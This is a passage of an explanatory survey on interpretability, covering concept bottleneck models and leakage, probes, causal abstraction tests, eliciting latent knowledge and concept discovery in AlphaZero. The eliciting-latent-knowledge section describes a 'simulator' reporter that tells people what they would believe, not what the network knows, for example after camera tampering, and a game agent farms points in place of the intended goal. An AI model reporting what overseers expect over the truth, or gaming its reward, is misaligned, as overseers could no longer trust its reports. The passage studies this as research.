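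Even concepts rounded to yes or no can carry unintended information when there are many of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million inputs, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts captured more about the digits than they expected.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the network a spare, unnamed position for whatever the named concepts leave out. In an artificial task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts held, and the network received labels for only two. The spare position did not reliably learn the third concept, and the named positions still leaked. Training the positions to be uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry a good deal of information about each other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes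 adding a component that is trained to predict each internal representation from its concept alone, which discourages the representation from holding anything else.

Leakage often occurs because a concept is missing from the list. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts covers, so training pushes the network to encode that information in a score such as "tumour grade". They advise designers to begin by training several classifiers on the true concepts. If even the most flexible classifier does badly, the list is probably incomplete. The designer must then either round the scores and lose accuracy, or keep them fractional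 and accept leakage.

The gap between the two is therefore a useful test for vocabulary failure. If the bank's model got much worse after rounding, the loan officers would know a concept was missing, but they would still have to find out which one.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, and often match ordinary networks in accuracy. Parisini and colleagues are sceptical of these models because they find that the high accuracy comes mainly from extra information about the answer contained in those lists.

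### Concept lists written by language models

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used other models to name the concepts and label the pictures. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases too close to a class name, because the concept "lemon" would not explain why a picture was classified as "lemon".

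Oikarinen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture, to tie each position in the bottleneck to a phrase. They trained each position's value to rise and fall across the training pictures with CLIP's score for its phrase, and dropped the phrases that no position could match. For each class, the second stage computes a weighted sum of only 25 to 35 concepts, which is close to the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed for human readers.

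| Picture collection | Concepts | Ordinary network | Label-free bottleneck | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 |

The limit on features per class, rather than the use of concepts, explains nearly half of this loss on ImageNet. An ordinary network whose last layer may use equally few features per class reaches 74.4% there. Generating the lists also takes little time or money. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which used GPT-3 in a similar way, reports that 500 sentences about a class took about five minutes and 20 cents to generate.

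On present evidence, deciding through named concepts lowers an image classifier's accuracy by roughly two to five percentage points, and by 6.5 on the birds if the second stage is trained only on true concepts. There is no loss where experts already define the answer by those concepts, as with the x-rays. Leakage may partly explain the smaller losses, so they are not a reliable estimate for a bottleneck that works as intended.

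In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked the grounding by comparing machine labels with human ones, and found that quality varied widely. On the birds, the best labelling model had a precision of 97% (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 90% (the share of true cases it found). On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, the best model had a precision of about 32% and a recall of about 30%, probably because such pictures look unlike the photographs it was trained on.

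Models often answered accurately even when their concepts were poor. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) repeats the test on the coloured shapes, scoring both answers and concepts with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The label-free bottleneck scored 0.96 on the answers but 0.57 on the concepts, while a model trained with human labels scored 0.99 on both. A model given only 0.71% of the human labels scored 0.94 on the answers and 0.77 on the concepts, so a few human labels produced better concepts than many machine labels.

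Debole and colleagues suspect that very long concept lists hide the problem, because thousands of scores can carry enough information to identify the class even if the phrases attached to them are wrong. They tested fairly small image-and-text models, and larger ones might label concepts more accurately. Better labels would not eliminate leakage, however, because they also measured it in models trained on expert labels.

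### SCoBots and the Pong paddle

A good move usually depends on how objects relate to one another, so policies need more than a list of properties. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) therefore built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which have two concept layers. The first lists the objects on the screen with their type, size, colour, and current and previous positions. The second applies ready-made functions to these objects to compute, for example, the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the results, and VIPER then copies it into a decision tree.

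A user can delete objects, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, and can use the concepts to define extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues call agents that receive this help "guided". They trained agents on nine Atari games and compared them with deep networks that received only the screen images.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
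| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The concept layers did not clearly reduce performance here, but the comparison favours them. SCoBots read the objects from the game's memory, while the deep networks had to find them in the pixels. Adding noise to the positions and hiding 5% of the objects noticeably worsened only the Kangaroo agents' performance, which partly eases this concern. More seriously, the deep networks were weak baselines. With an older version of the games and the usual training settings, the same kind of network scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo, far above any SCoBot.

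The large gains on Skiing came from extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags. On Kangaroo, the unguided agent learned to stay on the bottom floor punching monkeys, which earns more points than climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo. A reward for moving towards the baby made the guided agent complete the level every time.

In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an unguided agent and found that it chose moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

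They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as before. Both the SCoBots and the deep networks, which had scored about 17 points, dropped to the level of random play, which scores −20.7. Importance maps had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player.

To repair the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. It scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play the version with the invisible opponent. Hiding the opponent doesn't change this agent's inputs, so its score should be the same in both versions, apart from chance.

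The tree shows what went wrong with the SCoBot. The evidence against the deep networks is less direct, because they were never trained on screens with a missing paddle and may have failed for that reason. Delfosse and colleagues therefore included a variant in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after each return until the player hits the ball. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer suite of Atari games, offers the same "lazy enemy" as a standard option.

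An earlier paper had shown a sign of this fault, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents trained on a home-made Pong against a paddle that always followed the ball did no better than random against other opponents, including humans. The paper suggested that the agents were using the opposing paddle to locate the ball. The SCoBot added a readable rule that confirmed this suspicion in its own case, and a way to remove the concept.

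### Transformers built to be readable

Bottlenecks with named concepts fit language models poorly, because the next word can depend on almost anything and nobody can list the concepts in advance. Designers have therefore mostly made the units inside such models simpler, with fewer active at a time, and looked for their meanings after training. An early example, Codebook Features, forces each activation into a combination of a few codes from a fixed set, and two papers from July 2026 go further.

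*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck in every layer of a transformer. An activation can pass through only as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, much as in a sparse autoencoder. Unlike an autoencoder's features, these directions are all that later computation can use. To save memory, the model calculates each direction from the feature's number when needed. Each feature therefore has a direction before training but no meaning, and researchers have to find out afterwards what it came to represent.

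Mack and colleagues' larger model has 1.3 billion parameters. After training on 20 billion tokens, it predicted text about as well as an ordinary model of similar design did after 3 billion. They estimate that their design needs 8 to 14 times as much training to reach the same ability as an ordinary model. They cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for another approach, which sets most of a network's weights to zero.

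Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds units from two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes A × B, which reads as "A and B", and the other computes A × (1 − B), or "A and not B". For the readings to make sense, the detectors should be close to 0 or 1, so training penalises v(1 − v) for each value v. At first this wrecked the model. With μ as a detector's mean value,

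average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

The penalty is zero for a detector that switches cleanly between 0 and 1, but also for one stuck at 0, which is easier to learn. Oskin therefore required every detector to keep varying. In the resulting model, 78% of the detectors in the feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) switched cleanly between 0 and 1 in response to the input. The model predicted text as well as a conventional one.

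Oskin calls these units named, but the names describe only the operations. A reader can understand "A and not B" but still has to discover what A and B stand for. Only about half of the feed-forward detectors could be matched to a category of words, and most of the others were abstract. The units in both transformers are easier to study than ordinary neurons, but neither design guarantees that any of them will have a human name. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, assigns each unit a name in advance, though the unit may not end up representing the concept it is named for.

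## When a translation counts as correct, from 2021

To name part of a network is to claim that it represents something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for such a claim to be true. For part of an activation to represent "skull on the left", it must carry information about the skull, and the system must use that information to do its task. It must also be possible for the part to be wrong, for example when a ladder puts it in the state a skull normally would and the agent refuses to move left.

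### What a probe can read

A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, like the classifiers behind concept vectors. Some probes can draw only a flat boundary, but others are small neural networks that can learn almost any property as long as the activation still identifies the input. A high score from one of these may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the original network has learned.

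Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with the language model ELMo. Their probes read one word's activation and chose its part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They define

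selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

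Some researchers question selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues for measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity. Researchers still use control tasks, however. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among internal states from the same position in a model's reasoning, and all 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels.

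Even a selective probe, like a concept vector, leaves open whether the network uses the information.

### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It has three neurons, which compute a + b, a + b + c, and c. The output copies the second neuron, and the other two don't affect it. For the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read a + b from the first neuron perfectly without any training, but removing that neuron would not change the output.

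Their test for use starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm, in this case that the network computes S = a + b and then adds c. They run the algorithm on a source input, (4, 5, 6), which makes S equal to 9. They then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace S with the 9 from the source, which gives 9 + 3 = 12.

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network. Putting the source's 9 into the first neuron leaves the output at 6, so the hypothesis fails for that neuron. If another network had the same three neurons but output the sum of the first and third, the swap would give 9 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

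One such success is weak evidence, because with these two inputs a network that first computed b + c would also output 12 after the swap (1 + 11), and so would one that first computed a + c (2 + 10). With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the output would be 13 if the network first computed a + b, 16 if it first computed b + c, and 15 if it first computed a + c. For numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair, and a similar test confirms where the network stores c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of what the network computes but correctly predicts the result of every swap.

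Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree:

interchange accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

Interchange accuracy is like fidelity, except that it compares outputs after interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a network that computes "A and B" correctly for all four possible inputs but agrees with the obvious algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

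Geiger and colleagues also compared probes and swaps in BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered the relation between the sentences' noun phrases from nearly every location tested, even after correcting for selectivity, but swaps worked in only a few locations.

### Finding the right directions

Swapping whole neurons fails if a network spreads a concept over several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two neurons are

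h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's p should change the answer to "true". But the source's h₁ is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so swapping that neuron leaves the answer at "false".

The two neurons hold p and q, rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives the neurons values of 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the answer changes as it should.

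Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. With R as the rotation and h as the activation, it computes

new activation = R⁻¹[R · h(base), with chosen coordinates taken from R · h(source)]

Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network and the algorithm do not change.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis that the network first compares the objects within each pair reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. When they aligned the hypothesis with whole neurons instead, the best accuracy was 60% using a search and 73% starting from the learned rotation.

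Even a perfect score may not establish what a network represents. In BERT, certain directions behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split those directions into separate parts for the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT was storing the two words side by side, so "entailment" was the wrong name for those directions. The same check on the small network scored about 50%, no better than chance, which supports the view that it had learned "same" as a separate concept.

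### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an improved version of the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices. It answered correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms that would solve the task.

| Hypothesis | Best interchange accuracy | Typical score with a random rotation |
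|---|---|---|
| Check whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check the lower and upper prices separately | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Find the midpoint and measure the distance from it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Store the whole range as one item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Suppose the range is $2 to $7, the base amount is $1.50 and the source amount is $5. Under the first hypothesis, swapping in the source's value for "above the lower price" should change Alpaca's answer from "no" to "yes", because $1.50 is below the upper price.

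The two hypotheses about boundary checks clearly did best. The results carried over to new conditions, so the search alone does not explain their lead. Directions that Wu and colleagues found with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. Directions found with "yes" and "no" still scored 0.83 when the instructions asked for "True" and "False".

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. It reached at most 69%, about the same as always choosing the most common answer, and fell to 0% under every change of conditions.

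The search covers only algorithms that someone has proposed, so Alpaca may use a fifth method that nobody tested. A low score may also mean only that the search missed the right directions.

### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a restrictive kind of translation, and networks may store some information in ways that no rotation can isolate. The obvious remedy is to allow more flexible maps between activations and concepts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, the test becomes meaningless. Any algorithm for a task can then achieve a perfect match with any network that meets five assumptions:

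1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can use the activation as a label for the input and look up the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's output. The algorithm's structure then comes from the map, and the network supplies only labels and outputs.

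These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was close to 100% even for language models with random weights. When the map was a rotation, the match was near perfect only for the fully trained model, and scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

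Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the rotations for this reason but say they cannot formally justify doing so. Without a restriction on the map, every hypothesis passes, but to restrict it researchers must assume an answer to how networks store information, which is part of what they want to find out.

In their 2025 reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if the definition is loose enough. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such match explains the network, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs nobody used to find the match.

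The evidence favours this reply. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed when they used different names for training and testing, and Wu and colleagues' match with an untrained network failed in the same way. Prediction on new inputs is therefore a better standard than interchange accuracy alone, but it doesn't specify how different the new inputs must be, and some false matches pass it.

### Parasite features

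Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that false matches can occur even with linear maps. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They then add a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on the model's output. A linear map can link this neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "gender" through this map then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. They call this a parasite feature, and found examples in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

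A similar trick can make the adding network that ignores its first neuron pass the test. Let u₁ be the first neuron and u₂ the second neuron minus the first. For the base (1, 2, 3), both equal 3. Replacing u₁ with 9, its value for the source (4, 5, 6), and translating back sets both the second neuron and the output to u₁ + u₂ = 12. This works for every pair of inputs, so testing on new numbers would not reveal the mistake, but deleting the first neuron would, because the network would still add correctly.

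In a large model, one cannot simply delete the unused direction, because it is not a separate neuron. Sutter and colleagues conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network a concept is represented.

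### Translator or simulator

The tests so far compare a network with an algorithm that people already understand. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get the truth from a network that has information its users lack. They imagine a network, the predictor, that forecasts what cameras will show after a series of actions. In their main example, the cameras are trained on a diamond. Some actions would lead to a theft that the cameras show, while others would tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still seemed to be there after it was gone.

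The natural plan is to train a second network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. People supply the correct answers for cases they can judge. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and gives that answer.

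| Case | Person's answer | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, cameras working | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Theft in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft hidden by a faked picture | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the training data contain only the first two cases, both reporters have zero error, so the data give no reason to prefer either. If the data also included the third case, people would label it "safe", and training would penalise the translator for being right. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten applies the same reasoning to chatbots, arguing that even a list of training answers with no mistakes doesn't distinguish telling the truth from telling people what they believe.

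The bank could run into this problem if it trained a reporter on the reasons its loan officers give for refusals. The officers' reasons would be right on ordinary applications. But for the 45 applicants whose only obstacle was their relay accounts, an officer might guess "income". A reporter that had learned to imitate officers would give the same answer, even if the network's activations clearly represented the accounts.

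The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to make the simulator harder to learn. It would reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state, since a simulator ignores much of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one imaginary world that fits the video, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward but are no more truthful than the simulator's.

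The argument does not establish that training would produce a simulator. Two reporters with the same error need not be equally easy to learn, and a translator might be simpler if the predictor described the world much as people do. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. The argument also gives people who need only a method that usually works a reason to test reporters on cases where appearances mislead and the truth is known. According to *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, the core difficulty is learning to map an AI's model of the world to a person's.

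### Concepts that two agents must share

Whether such a map exists at all depends on the concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions that guarantee one in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents that assign the same probabilities to everything they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent L is natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

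- **Mediation:** once L is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out L.

Suppose one agent has a natural latent L, and the other has some latent M that also satisfies mediation. Then L must be a function of M, so anyone who knows M can work out L. The proof for the exact case takes one line. With H for remaining uncertainty and I for shared information, both in bits,

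H(L | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) = 0

The inequality holds because X₁ and X₂ each determine L. Any uncertainty about L left after learning M would be information that X₁ and X₂ still shared, and mediation rules that out.

For example, a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 100 flips. One agent thinks in terms of the coin's bias, and the other in terms of which of four machines made the coin. Two of the machines make each type of coin. The bias is natural because it accounts for everything the batches have in common and can almost certainly be worked out from either batch alone. Someone who knows the machine can therefore work out the bias, but knowing the bias isn't enough to tell which of two machines made the coin.

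If each batch is a single flip, redundancy fails, because one flip only reduces the uncertainty between the two equally likely biases from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. Wentworth and Lorell show that the conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. Without them, two agents who agree about observations may still translate a particular concept, but their agreement does not ensure it.

The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still need to work out which words refer to which latents. They intuitively expect systems with limited capacity to settle on natural latents often, but the theorem does not prove this.

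The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is also demanding. The bank's network and its loan officers do not meet it if the network predicts that money will leave certain accounts within hours and the officers do not. In the diamond example, the predictor and a person might make the same predictions about the video, but a good enough fake looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the video does not reveal the diamond's location. The location is therefore not a natural latent over the video, and the theorem does not guarantee that the predictor's knowledge of it can be translated.

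## Machine concepts that have no human word, from 2022

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to agents that make the same predictions. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not meet this condition, because it predicts the outcome of a position better than they do. It may therefore depend on distinctions that no human player makes.

Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, described this possibility with two overlapping circles in a 2022 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. One circle, H, contains what humans represent, meaning their concepts and the knowledge and abilities these support. The other, M, contains what machines represent. The part of M outside the overlap, written M−H, contains what only machines have. According to the abstract of the talk, *Beyond interpretability*, the ultimate goal is a language, imperfect but useful, through which people could learn from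 AI.

Network Dissection, TCAV and concept bottlenecks all work in the overlap, because a person has to supply each concept in advance. The standard example of M−H is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it.

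A surprising move is weak evidence of an unknown concept, though. Thompson's endgame table, which lay outside Michie's human window, beat two masters' best efforts without containing any concepts. A program can also outplay people by using concepts they already have and calculating further ahead.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up human concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested which human concepts it had developed anyway. They studied only its neural network, which estimates good moves and the likely result, and not the search through possible continuations that AlphaZero also uses.

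The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation formulas of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers coded another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from each of the network's 20 main blocks, at many points during the network's million training steps. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network served as baselines.

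The probes detected many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, after which their scores rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically climbed through the first ten blocks and then levelled off. Another test predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the values beginners learn, such as a queen being worth about nine pawns. Material and control of space began to matter early in training, while king safety and mobility did not matter much until later.

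McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead when it evaluates a position, while Stockfish does this in its search.

Further results suggest where unfamiliar concepts might be. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. Stockfish's measure of material became harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

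AlphaZero also learned chess differently from humans. Nearly all recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 began with the same pawn move, so the choice of first move carried only 0.33 bits of information. By the end of the twentieth century, this had risen to 1.87 bits among top players. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely, which is 4.32 bits, and this fell to 2.86 bits as it trained.

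Separate training runs also produced different results. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two of the four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply between 86% and 89%. Some of what looks like a machine's distinctive understanding of chess may therefore be due to chance in one training run.

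### Searching for concepts nobody has named

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find concepts in M−H and teach them to people. They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

AlphaZero's search produces a tree of continuations from each position. One line through the tree is the plan it chooses, and others are lines it examined and rejected. If a concept motivates the plan, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected line. The method looks for the concept vector v that minimises

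‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. The optimisation problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. If the plan avoids something instead of pursuing it, the inequality is reversed. The researchers discard pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

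In an invented example, each activation has three numbers and the margin is 1. Subtracting the rejected line's activation from the chosen line's gives (1, 0, −2) after one move and (2, −1, −2) after two. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (0, 0, −0.5), so the plan seems to be about lowering the third number. If another rejected line, which branches off later, gives a difference of (1, 0, 1), the first vector fails this new condition, and the smallest vector that meets all three is (1, 0, 0). The plan now seems to be about raising the first number. Schut and colleagues therefore compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it at several points.

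A simpler version of the method was tested on concepts that already have names. On positions reserved for testing, the required inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts about individual pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme could also improve its play on puzzles about that theme. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the vector can affect which move AlphaZero chooses.

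### Two filters, for teachability and novelty

One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers per activation, so many meaningless vectors can satisfy a few dozen inequalities. They kept a vector only if it passed two tests.

The first test was whether another network could learn from a candidate vector. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained on some of the prototypes and then attempted the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

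The surviving concepts could be taught with little training. The later journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions, so the prototypes may partly be good general lessons in chess.

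The second test was for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. With the same number of directions k from each set, they calculated

novelty = error in rebuilding v from human-game directions − error in rebuilding v from AlphaZero-game directions

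They kept a vector only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

The novelty test compares games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters already understand it but rarely play it because it is risky against a human opponent or takes too long to calculate at the board. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and that describing it in existing words will make it sound familiar.

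### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-authored the 2022 study, so he had already examined AlphaZero's play closely.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose moves without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its analysis. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

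| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which fits the preprint's score of 7 out of 16 (44%) better than the article's own score of 7 out of 15.

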